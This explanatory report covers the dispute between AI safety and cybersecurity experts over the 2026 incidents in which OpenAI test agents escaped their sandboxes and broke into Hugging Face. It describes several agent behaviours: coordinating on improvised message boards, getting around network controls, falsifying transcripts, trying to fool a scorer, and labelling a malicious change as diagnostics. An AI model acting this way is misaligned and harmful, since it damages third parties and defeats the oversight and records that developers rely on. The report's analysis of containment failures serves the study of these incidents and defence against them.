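# The dispute between AI safety and cybersecurity experts over how to control powerful AI

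## What Time reported, and who the two communities are

The AI safety community consists of researchers and advocates who study how advanced artificial intelligence could hurt people on a large scale, especially by pursuing aims that nobody intended. The cybersecurity community protects computer systems from intruders and investigates break-ins. For years the two had fairly little to do with each other. Now that AI models can themselves break into computers, both communities are working on these models, and they disagree about how to control them.

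Booth (2026) reported the dispute in Time magazine on 20 October, in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*. Booth writes that the two communities disagree about how to keep AI under control as it grows more powerful, and about who gets to decide whether it is safe. The dispute had intensified over the summer, after AI models under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September some researchers wanted AI development to slow down, as Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reported. Security experts in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) said that established security practice and policy could largely control the risk. The question of who decides had also come up. When three prominent voices on AI risk briefed US senators in September, Lee (2026), in *Secure What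 Is Already Here*, complained that nobody from cybersecurity, forensics or incident response was in the room.

Dividing the experts into two communities is a simplification. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for National Public Radio, describes the wider argument over AI as a contest among many factions. Many people also belong to both communities. The 420 scientists who signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) include Yoshua Bengio, among the best-known voices on AI risk, and the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh.

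### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI model can break into an online shop. Its staff build a copy of a shop, hide a file in the database, and score the model on whether it retrieves it. This is an *evaluation*, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves.

The staff give the model a command line and let it take as many steps as it needs, such as scanning the shop, reading the result, and trying one password after another. A model that uses tools like this to carry out a task over many steps is called an *agent*. It runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that should keep it from affecting outside systems. The sandbox is one part of *containment*, the technical limits on what an agent can reach and do, whatever it is trying to do. These might include limits on which network addresses it can contact and which passwords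 it holds. The strictest version is an air gap, meaning no internet connection, and *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* recommends it as the starting point for any model that can hack.

Now suppose somebody left one connection open so that the agent could download software. The shop is hard to break into, so the agent uses the open connection to get into the company's real file server, finds a copy of the hidden file there and submits it for full marks.

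Containment has clearly failed, but *alignment* is a separate question. The word means the match between what a model tries to do and what its developers and users intend. Hall's Scientific American article, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, describes it as matching a model's behaviour and apparent objectives to what humans want. The staff wanted to learn whether the model could break into the shop, while the agent went after the file. These aims diverged as soon as there was a shorter way to the file, so by this definition the agent was misaligned, even though it did exactly what the scoring rewarded. A security engineer might reply that nobody should have left the connection open.

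A *threat model* is a stated account of who or what might attack, how, and why. Suppose the staff wrote one before the test that listed criminals seeking customer data and a foreign spy service seeking the model itself, but not the agent. They would have designed every defense to keep intruders out rather than to contain the agent.

### The AI safety community

AI safety developed within machine learning research. In 2016 Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and several colleagues described it mainly as a problem of accidents in learning systems, and treated security as a related field. Qi, Huang and colleagues tell this history in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), the fullest comparison of the two disciplines from before the break-ins.

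By their account, a safety failure is harm that a system does to the world around it. Such failures range from a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian to an AI system escaping human control, and neither requires an attacker. One of their examples is a robot that meets its goal of an environment free of mess by disabling its own vision so that it finds none. Another is an agent that learns to stop its operators from shutting it down because a shutdown would interrupt its task. In 2024 Qi and colleagues still called risks like this last one speculative and futuristic.

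For many people in the community, though, the far end of the range is the reason they work in the field. Hall reported that Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 percent. Some of the most worried people, including Hubinger, work for the developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Others work in universities, government institutes and research organisations such as Redwood Research. The community also has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good.

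### The cybersecurity community

Cybersecurity is older and much larger than AI safety. *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* puts the profession at about 5 million people. It was written by the founder of Mileva Security Labs, an Australian company that trains security staff to protect AI systems. Most security professionals work for organisations that set their priorities and training budgets. Day to day, they worry about ransomware, malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays, along with privacy breaches and regulators. They learn from security blogs, YouTube channels and the BSides conferences, and seldom from LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion about AI safety. They have also heard a decade of sales pitches for revolutionary AI products, many of which, the founder jokes, were Excel macros. This is the impression of one practitioner,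 who sells courses to security professionals. But it suggests that the two fields may be distant because few employers pay their security staff to think about superintelligence, rather than because of a clash of principle.

In cybersecurity, a failure is the loss of a property that somebody meant to protect, whether or not the loss causes harm. The traditional properties are confidentiality (only authorised people can read the data), integrity (nobody has tampered with the data or the system) and availability (users can use the system when they need it).

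Qi and colleagues show what difference this makes with an argument over jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's restrictions. Critics said jailbreak research was overblown, since a chatbot tricked into explaining how to build a bomb gave naive and impractical instructions. They had a point about harm to the world. But the quality of the instructions hardly matters to a security researcher, because an attacker got past the developer's guardrail, and a guardrail that fails today will also fail when a later model is more capable.

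### What each side accepts as evidence

The two fields also do different sums. Let *d* be the design of a system, *x* a situation it meets, and *L* the damage that results. Qi and colleagues describe the usual safety problem as one of average risk and the usual security problem as a game against an opponent, which come out roughly as follows:

- Safety: choose *d* to minimise the expected value of *L(d, x)*, with *x* drawn from the situations the system normally meets.
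- Security: choose *d* to minimise the maximum of *L(d, x)*, over every *x* that an attacker can bring about.

A fault that ordinary use triggers once in a million times is close to negligible as a source of accidents, but it may be fatal under attack, because an attacker who controls the trigger can set it off every time. Data on past accidents are good evidence about future accidents but poor evidence about attackers, who change their methods. Security researchers therefore put great weight on a single working attack, which is often enough to discredit a defence. Safety researchers can reasonably keep a measure that a determined attacker would defeat if it reduces accidents.

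Qi and colleagues warn that people preoccupied with strong attackers may neglect cheap measures that prevent accidents, while people preoccupied with accidents may overlook what an attacker could do with the system on purpose. They searched the technical report on Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. None of the five uses of "security" was in a discussion of AI security.

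The agent in the invented test fits neither calculation very well. Nobody attacked the company, but the agent found the open connection by searching, not by chance. It tried one route after another until something worked, which is how an attacker finds the one-in-a-million fault. Qi and colleagues allow for a grey area between accident and attack, but a capable agent pursuing a score is much harder to classify than their example of a bored user who feeds a chatbot nasty inputs for fun.

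### What people mean by "AI security"

The phrase "AI security" probably causes more confusion than any of the terms above, because the two communities use it to mean different things.

Many cybersecurity people take it to mean protecting AI systems in use from manipulation. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the model will read (prompt injection) or corrupt the data it learns from (poisoning). The founder of Mileva explains in *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* (2026) why this work needs its own skills. If a flaw in ordinary software exposes medical records, a programmer can patch the code. If a model has memorised the records and an attacker gets it to reveal them, no single patch will fix the problem. The owner may have to retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions or accept the risk.

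Others use the phrase to mean protecting the model from theft. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo write about securing frontier models against sophisticated attackers, including states. The Mileva founder sees this meaning becoming dominant among AI safety people, and objects that a well-guarded laboratory can still release a model that any outsider can manipulate.

Another meaning is the use of AI to attack or defend other systems. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos can find software flaws, which a criminal could exploit or a vendor could repair.

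The phrase can also mean security against the AI itself. At the *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research described advanced AI as a possible insider threat, a term security people normally use for an employee who abuses legitimate access. Of the four meanings, this one bears most directly on the break-ins. The security professionals in the Mileva founder's account leave it out when asked to define the phrase.

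So two people can agree that a company needs better AI security but have different plans for it. One will restrict access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the other will block the agent's access to the internet. Securing the weights may do nothing to keep the agent offline.

Security practitioners, in turn, can misread the word "safety." The founder of Mileva says many of them hear it as abstract talk about the Terminator. Others hear it as a boast. ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* includes the complaint that people at frontier laboratories talk about safety all the time while their training runs have the security culture of a graduate-student computer lab. People also disagree about the word "rogue." Qi and colleagues list uncontrolled rogue AIs among the long-term concerns of safety research, without scare quotes. Techdirt, a technology policy site,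 calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and hides the real issues.

### How the two fields grew apart

The distinction between safety and security is older than AI. In aviation, safety covers maintenance standards and operating procedures, while security covers passenger screening and cockpit doors. Nuclear treaties also treated accidents and malicious acts separately. Qi and colleagues add that the United States often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, which could expose weaknesses in its own defences. Chinese and Russian each have one word for both safety and security, *anquan* and *bezopasnost* respectively.

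AI research inherited the division, and funders reinforced it. The US defence research agency DARPA funded work on defending AI against deliberate deception, while the National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems expressly excluded research on securing them against adversaries. A 2021 workshop brought both groups together and called for more collaboration, and in May 2024 Qi and colleagues were still arguing for it. The choice of word also has consequences for regulation. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), safety regulation would emphasise testing before release and robust models, whereas security regulation would require cybersecurity standards and incident response.

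People read a lot into the two words when Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute would focus on dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and would have a new team on criminal misuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start.

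Most observers thought the new name signalled a real change at the institute. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute was turning to cybersecurity and crime. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) acknowledged that a name can be just a name, but saw a potentially dangerous narrowing in this case. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interpreted the institute's defence partnership as a turn towards military and national security uses of frontier AI.

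On paper, the British government remained worried about loss of control after renaming its institute the AI Security Institute. Ten days after the renaming, a minister told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and gave the institute a critical part in dealing with those risks, according to a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and the mission statement doesn't use the words "safety" or "security" except in the institute's name.

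## The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a real test much like the invented one at the online shop. Agents got out through a service meant for downloading software, then broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test. Agents at OpenAI had been getting around their restrictions since May, and they did it again on 19 July, this time on the company's own research computers.

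### RubyGems and the German wiki

RubyGems is the standard repository of add-on packages for the Ruby programming language. On 11 and 12 May, bot accounts flooded it with more than 500 junk packages, some carrying code that exploits software flaws, according to SecurityWeek. The maintainers closed new registrations, deleted the malicious packages and reported that existing packages were intact. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* reported that the attack targeted the repository's own engineers and staff. The Hacker News (2026) wrote at the time that nobody knew who was behind it.

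The evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the May attack on RubyGems is much weaker than the evidence linking them to the other incidents. OpenAI's account of what its agents did in May does not mention RubyGems. The agents did use a malicious Ruby package in July, but against a server inside OpenAI, so this is not evidence that they attacked RubyGems in May. Without confirmation from the maintainers or OpenAI, the attack is best treated as unsolved.

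In the same week, agents began writing to DseWiki, an old German-language wiki for programmers. Techzine reported that Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety foundation Nightingale, Cormac Slade Byrd and other researchers found the pages in late August while investigating unauthorised behaviour by agents. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers counted 18,000 messages over six weeks, from agents using 3,700 self-chosen names. The agents swapped test answers, ways around their sandbox and ideas for attacking the wiki. Their tasks seem to have had a time limit, and Willison, who compiled a timeline of the messages, suggests this is why they cooperated so readily.

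The agents cooperated quite well. One agent posted a way around the sandbox, and another reported using it successfully 14 minutes later, according to TechSpot. When a moderator began deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, an agent made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is good but circumstantial. About half of the user names pointed to the company ("OpenAIResearcher" was one), and the researchers also cite visits from internet addresses that OpenAI owns. TechSpot noted in September that the attribution still lacked independent confirmation. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* included a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the activity on the German wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face break-in and would not have featured in a report on it. The spokesperson did not dispute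 that the agents were OpenAI's. According to Techzine, Reuters' sources said that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks.

Anyone can edit DseWiki, so the agents did not break in by posting there. But their posts suggest that the habit of leaving notes for other agents was not limited to one test. Volunteers soon found more such sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes the wiki's agents only as "believed to be" OpenAI's.

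### The message board inside OpenAI

Most of what is known about events inside OpenAI comes from a technical report the company published on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives an outside account of how the agents behaved.

Agents in OpenAI's research sandboxes got software packages from Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines as an internal store. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get out through Artifactory and failed, but accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a different file deliberately left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

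Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, using the ordinary password that OpenAI had given all of them for downloading packages. By 26 May some had reached the internet, partly by using information from the notes. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time.

A month later, agents taking a hacking test gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic knocked out Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI then replaced the compromised store with a fresh one, blocked the routes the agents had used and told JFrog about the flaw. Tests of this kind resumed on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders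 responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. ExploitGym's developers estimate that roughly 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the flaw the agent is told to use. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

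On 8 July one of these agents concluded that its task was impossible. It noticed that other agents were using the same store and started a new message board there to ask for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting. Some had found another flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet.

Hugging Face attracted the agents because it holds datasets and records of earlier tests. On 10 July an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next day it uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers return internal files. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's servers. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 dataset-processing workers in Hugging Face's live system and downloaded four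 private code repositories. Starting from one worker, they gained administrative access across several of the company's computing clusters in less than 13 hours.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including every important coordinator, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process killed them but could not identify it. The attack was therefore already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

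Hugging Face had caught the intrusion itself, with the help of AI that sifts security alerts. It then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On 16 July, the company announced that an autonomous agent system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI yet knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its own data had been affected.

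On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that their agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The attribution of this attack to OpenAI's agents is firmer than any of the others because the victim and the developer each collected evidence before they shared it, and the evidence matched.

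### The actions of 19 July

OpenAI had started looking because of an alert on 19 July about a separate incident. In that incident, agents in one sandbox had used a recently published operating system flaw to take control of the machine running the sandbox, and had then moved on to connected machines.

In a separate test on the same day, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used it to make themselves administrators again. They then gained full control of a computing cluster in OpenAI's cloud and obtained access tokens for the service that stores the company's secrets. They also opened gateways that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. OpenAI writes that this model came from the same family as Astra, its next release, but was trained differently in the later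 stages, which shape much of a model's behaviour.

OpenAI says this episode did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. It is arguably more worrying for a developer than that break-in, because the agents inherited access from others that had run days before, and shutting down the earlier agents had not removed what they left behind. But OpenAI is the developer, the victim and the main source of information about the episode. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings of its investigation. The outside study of the agents' behaviour covered only the period up to 13 July.

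### METR's investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently of their developers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them on contract. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

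The investigators worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded what one agent did and included its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The investigators could not run the research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved (the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can also use). They also could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data, more than once. The roughly 285 transcripts available on their second visit covered only about 30 percent of the attack. They did not learn that agents had successfully falsified records until their third visit, when they had a nearly complete set.

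About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began. The agents were fairly well organised. One handed out around a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and late in the week some began signing messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own scores so that the rest could learn something.

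Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this scorer. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anybody.

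Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. To study motive, they had an AI model label the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

- 97 showed an interest in the scorer or its source code.
- 89 were looking for task solutions or records of other attempts.
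- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials.
- 21 wrote of helping other agents.

When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely, and a record of an earlier attempt might be useful for either purpose, so the ranking is probably right but the percentages deserve little weight. The labels are also based on what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which may not fully explain what drove them.

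Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those examined, so that the record showed a different command or result from the real one. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious trial. In one, the transcript shows SPOOFTEST where the command should have printed REAL. The investigators cannot rule out having missed subtler falsification. In the transcripts, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automatic scorer, and often about evading automated security checks, but only rarely about deceiving people. One of the clearest exceptions was an agent that submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it as temporary diagnostics.

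The agents often noted that the attack went beyond their task. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. But one agent declined to take part after recognising the activity as malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, although it had itself found the stolen credentials. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

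Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), far too much for three people to read, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They did not notice it lying, but they are not confident that they would have. They also estimate that their data covered only a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

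OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They add that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it.

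The study's agreed questions matter more for the dispute than any of this. They covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether the test had contributed. They did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how training had produced such behaviour, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators do mention that improvised message boards have turned up in incidents with other companies' agents. The study therefore could not answer what a security professional would want to know about the safeguards or an alignment researcher about the training.

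### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI first described its part in the break-in on 21 July, the day after it made the connection. It blamed a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", in a passage that Cyber Daily quotes. The August report calls the second model an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The difference affects how close such a model appears to have been to public release, though a model closely related to Astra carried out some of the actions on 19 July.

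The July account also said the agents were seeking a solution to the test problem, according to PYMNTS's summary in *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. OpenAI still describes the attack as a by-product of attempts to solve the evaluation. That isn't wrong, but it omits the agents' long effort to make cheating look legitimate, which METR's work revealed.

Fortune (2026) reported that on 28 July OpenAI first named Artifactory as the software through which the agents had escaped. JFrog confirmed that it had fixed the flaw. Two days later eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported a further disclosure that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other services. They had also used a customer's sandbox at the cloud company Modal as a staging post, though Modal confirmed that its own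 platform was not compromised.

The largest revision concerns how long OpenAI had been seeing signs of trouble. In July it said that its security team had discovered the models' anomalous activity and that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. Both statements are true of the days around 19 July. The August report adds the messages and internet access that an internal team saw in May, the alarm of 27 June and the outage of 4 July. OpenAI now concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response. It could hardly have known all this within a day of making the connection, so the omissions don't necessarily mean it was hiding anything. But people who judged the incident in July lacked the facts most relevant to whether it could have been prevented.

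### What the clean-up and the investigation took

OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages. They began rebuilding the compromised cluster from scratch and later removed Artifactory from the research environment. By 23 July the company had shut down work involving the research model's family, except for one little-used version that it found and stopped on 29 July. It also ended training of the model and its derivatives, losing at least part of what it had spent on them. Hugging Face had staff working around the clock and advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

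Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in their six-day outside investigation. The figure covers using the models to read roughly a week of agent activity and excludes salaries.

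## The security view: known safeguards were missing

Many security professionals see the break-in at Hugging Face as a familiar kind of failure. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, makes the fullest case for this view in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. Horatau argues that OpenAI took a model trained to exploit software flaws, put it in an environment with security gaps and told it to be persistent, so nobody should have been surprised when it used them. On this view, what the agents achieved is evidence about the environment as much as about the model.

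### What security engineers assume

Security engineers expect intruders to get in. A web browser, for example, runs code from strangers whenever it opens a page, and the industry has struggled with leaky sandboxes for over 30 years. Horatau explains that engineers therefore design modern browsers assuming the sandbox will eventually fail, and put other barriers and monitoring behind it.

Security engineers also give each program and account only the access it needs, a rule known as least privilege, so an intruder who takes over one of them gains little. They split the network into segments so that one captured machine can't reach all the others. They keep logs and set alarms because some attacks will get past every barrier. They rehearse the response so that everyone knows before an attack who is allowed to switch off a server.

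Layers of defence provide their full combined protection only if they fail independently. If two barriers each stop 99 percent of attacks and their failures are unrelated, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. But if both depend on the same server, an intruder who captures that server gets past both at once. OpenAI's research environment had a weakness of this sort. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, points out that the entire escalation ran through one piece of shared infrastructure with broader access than it needed.

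### The break-in, stage by stage

In May, agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, OpenAI's package store, which accepted files from anyone with the shared password. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that agents didn't need this access to download software. They could ask a person or another agent to put the package in a folder that they could read but not write to. This would have prevented them from leaving notes in the store. It would also have slowed the research, since an agent that discovered partway through a task that it needed another package would have had to wait. A separate password for each run would have been less disruptive but also less secure. Agents could still have left notes, but OpenAI could have seen which run wrote them and cut off its access.

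By late June the agents controlled the store. The alarm of 27 June worked, leading responders to the right test, but they let the test continue. An ordinary response plan would have required them to stop any run that was scanning the network and using a server to get around its limits. Following such a plan means losing some computing time and occasionally responding to a false alarm. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the responders had stopped the run in June, they would probably have found the agents' administrator accounts a week earlier.

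Before OpenAI restarted testing on 7 July, after the outage, it replaced the store and withdrew the shared password. But agents could still write to the new store, and the store could still reach the internet. Within about a day, some agents were online again. OpenAI could have prevented this by suspending its hacking tests until it had separated the agents from anything connected to the internet. That might have delayed its measurements by days or weeks.

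On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet. The agent then got around them through the package store, using a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the store's developer knew about, so no existing patch would have stopped it. Keirstead's remedy is to leave agents no route to the internet. He said that high-security tests commonly sit behind a hardware data diode, which physically lets data travel in only one direction. Staff would then have to copy in everything a test needs beforehand, and the agents couldn't browse.

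OpenAI writes that it had balanced security against usefulness, because some of its research needed browsing or software packages. That is a reasonable reason to connect some research to the internet, but a poor reason to connect a hacking test with the filters off. OpenAI now seems to agree, since it has barred high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a cached service that specific tasks need.

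Cutting every route is harder than it sounds. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a note for defenders, gives an example. ChatGPT's sandbox blocked web traffic but still allowed the lookups that turn site names into addresses. The security company Check Point showed that these lookups could carry data out and commands in, and OpenAI fixed the problem in February 2026.

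The later stages took place on Hugging Face's side. The agents used credentials exposed in a public dataset. Making credentials expire within days would have left most exposed ones useless, but users' automated jobs would break whenever one expired. Expiry might only have delayed the agents, since anyone can open a Hugging Face account and upload a dataset.

The way Hugging Face handled uploads mattered more. It processed strangers' datasets on machines that also held some of the company's secrets. One specially made dataset caused a server to expose some of these secrets, and another then caused it to run commands. Elastic, a security company, traces both steps to the same piece of loading software. If Hugging Face had processed each upload in a sealed environment with no secrets, the agents might still have run commands but would have found little to steal. Sealing off every upload takes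 computing power, though, and would break some datasets that rely on unusual loading methods.

From there the agents spread quickly, because one stolen credential gave them high privileges on several systems, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. Narrower credentials would have limited the damage, but they also make more work for administrators and delay engineers who lack a permission they need.

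Hugging Face's detection system connected the signals but failed to page anyone in time, and it was a weekend. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln called this "the exact gap between seeing and stopping." Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This means more on-call work, and responders will sometimes be woken at night. Kyle Ryan of the start-up Pensar judged the whole episode "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense."

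All of this is easier to see afterwards, and some of these safeguards would have done little by themselves. The two that would probably have mattered most were stopping the run in June and cutting the hacking test off from anything connected to the internet. OpenAI could have done both without changing what the test measured. They would have taken time, but so did the clean-up, which used three million hours of AI chip time, according to a figure Lee cites from OpenAI's presentation.

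Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told CyberScoop that companies can monitor what agents do, restrict their permissions and look for unusual behaviour. These controls will "inevitably involve trade-offs in capability and speed," but Hartman sees this as a familiar problem in cybersecurity and no reason to treat harmful AI behaviour as unmanageable.

### What they conclude about AI risk

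Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, vice president of threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, thinks the break-ins are worth taking seriously but objects to how other people use them. He told CyberScoop that cybersecurity is "being used essentially as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments" when businesses should be hardening their systems and policymakers should be discussing solutions. ("Doomer" is an unflattering word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.) As he describes it, the argument is that AI will be able to hack everything, so it can control everything, and so it will kill us all.

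Guerrero-Saade says these steps don't support the conclusion. The Hugging Face break-in supports only the first step, and only weakly, because the agents depended on gaps that their targets could have closed. But he is describing the crudest form of the argument. The careful versions don't require an AI that can hack everything, and they rest on more than this one incident.

Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, makes a narrower claim. He told Hall that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents." He concedes that alignment seems a harder problem than the ones he works on, but argues that if the immediate danger is agents accessing systems they shouldn't, better security may be the more attainable remedy to start with. He makes no forecasts, so his view is compatible with expecting much worse from later models.

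Lee wants to divide the work among five fields. AI safety would define how a system should behave, while cybersecurity would test the system, its sandbox and the controls around it. Forensics would reconstruct what happened when the system crossed a boundary, incident response would contain the damage, and governance would decide which actions have to wait for a person's approval. Lee compares the first two jobs to teaching a teenager the rules of the road and making sure the car has working brakes and seatbelts.

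An agent that breaks out of its sandbox is therefore "an incident to investigate, not a personality quirk to study." An investigator would preserve the evidence, establish a timeline, contain the damage and assess the harm. Lee has the impression that testing at the leading AI companies still doesn't include enough forensics or incident response, but invites correction from anyone who runs the tests. OpenAI's handling of the June alarm fits this impression.

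However, AI safety has a rather small role in this scheme. Safety researchers also want to know why a model breaks rules it can recite, just as Lee's teenager may speed despite knowing the limit.

### The charge of negligence

If ordinary safeguards would have worked, leaving them out starts to look like negligence. Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, wrote in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* that the real story was a company failing to contain its own test while "a third party" suffered the consequences. WeLiveSecurity (2026), published by the security company ESET, also blames a human failing. Its account of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference rejects the idea that the attack was too fast to stop, since the trouble had been building since May.

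Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to the word "rogue" because it shifts some of the blame away from OpenAI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," Cools told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This is true, but OpenAI could hardly have left its hacking filters on, since they would have flagged the answers the test was meant to measure. It could, however, have avoided running the unfiltered test in an environment that the agents could escape. Cools also said that the system had followed specific instructions, but the evidence suggests otherwise. OpenAI told the agents to exploit particular programs, and many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face went beyond the task.

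OpenAI's responsibility for the break-in depends largely on what it could have foreseen. On 1 July one of its engineers, Abhishek Bhardwaj, told a conference that models might try to take control of their machines "in an overzealous fashion." He described how OpenAI isolated agents in small virtual machines, each with its own operating system core, to make escape much harder. The Stack, which reported the talk, also cited a Financial Times finding that OpenAI had been warned its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. On 20 July, OpenAI made these virtual machines compulsory for all work in the research environment where the break-in began, which implies that some of that work had been running without them.

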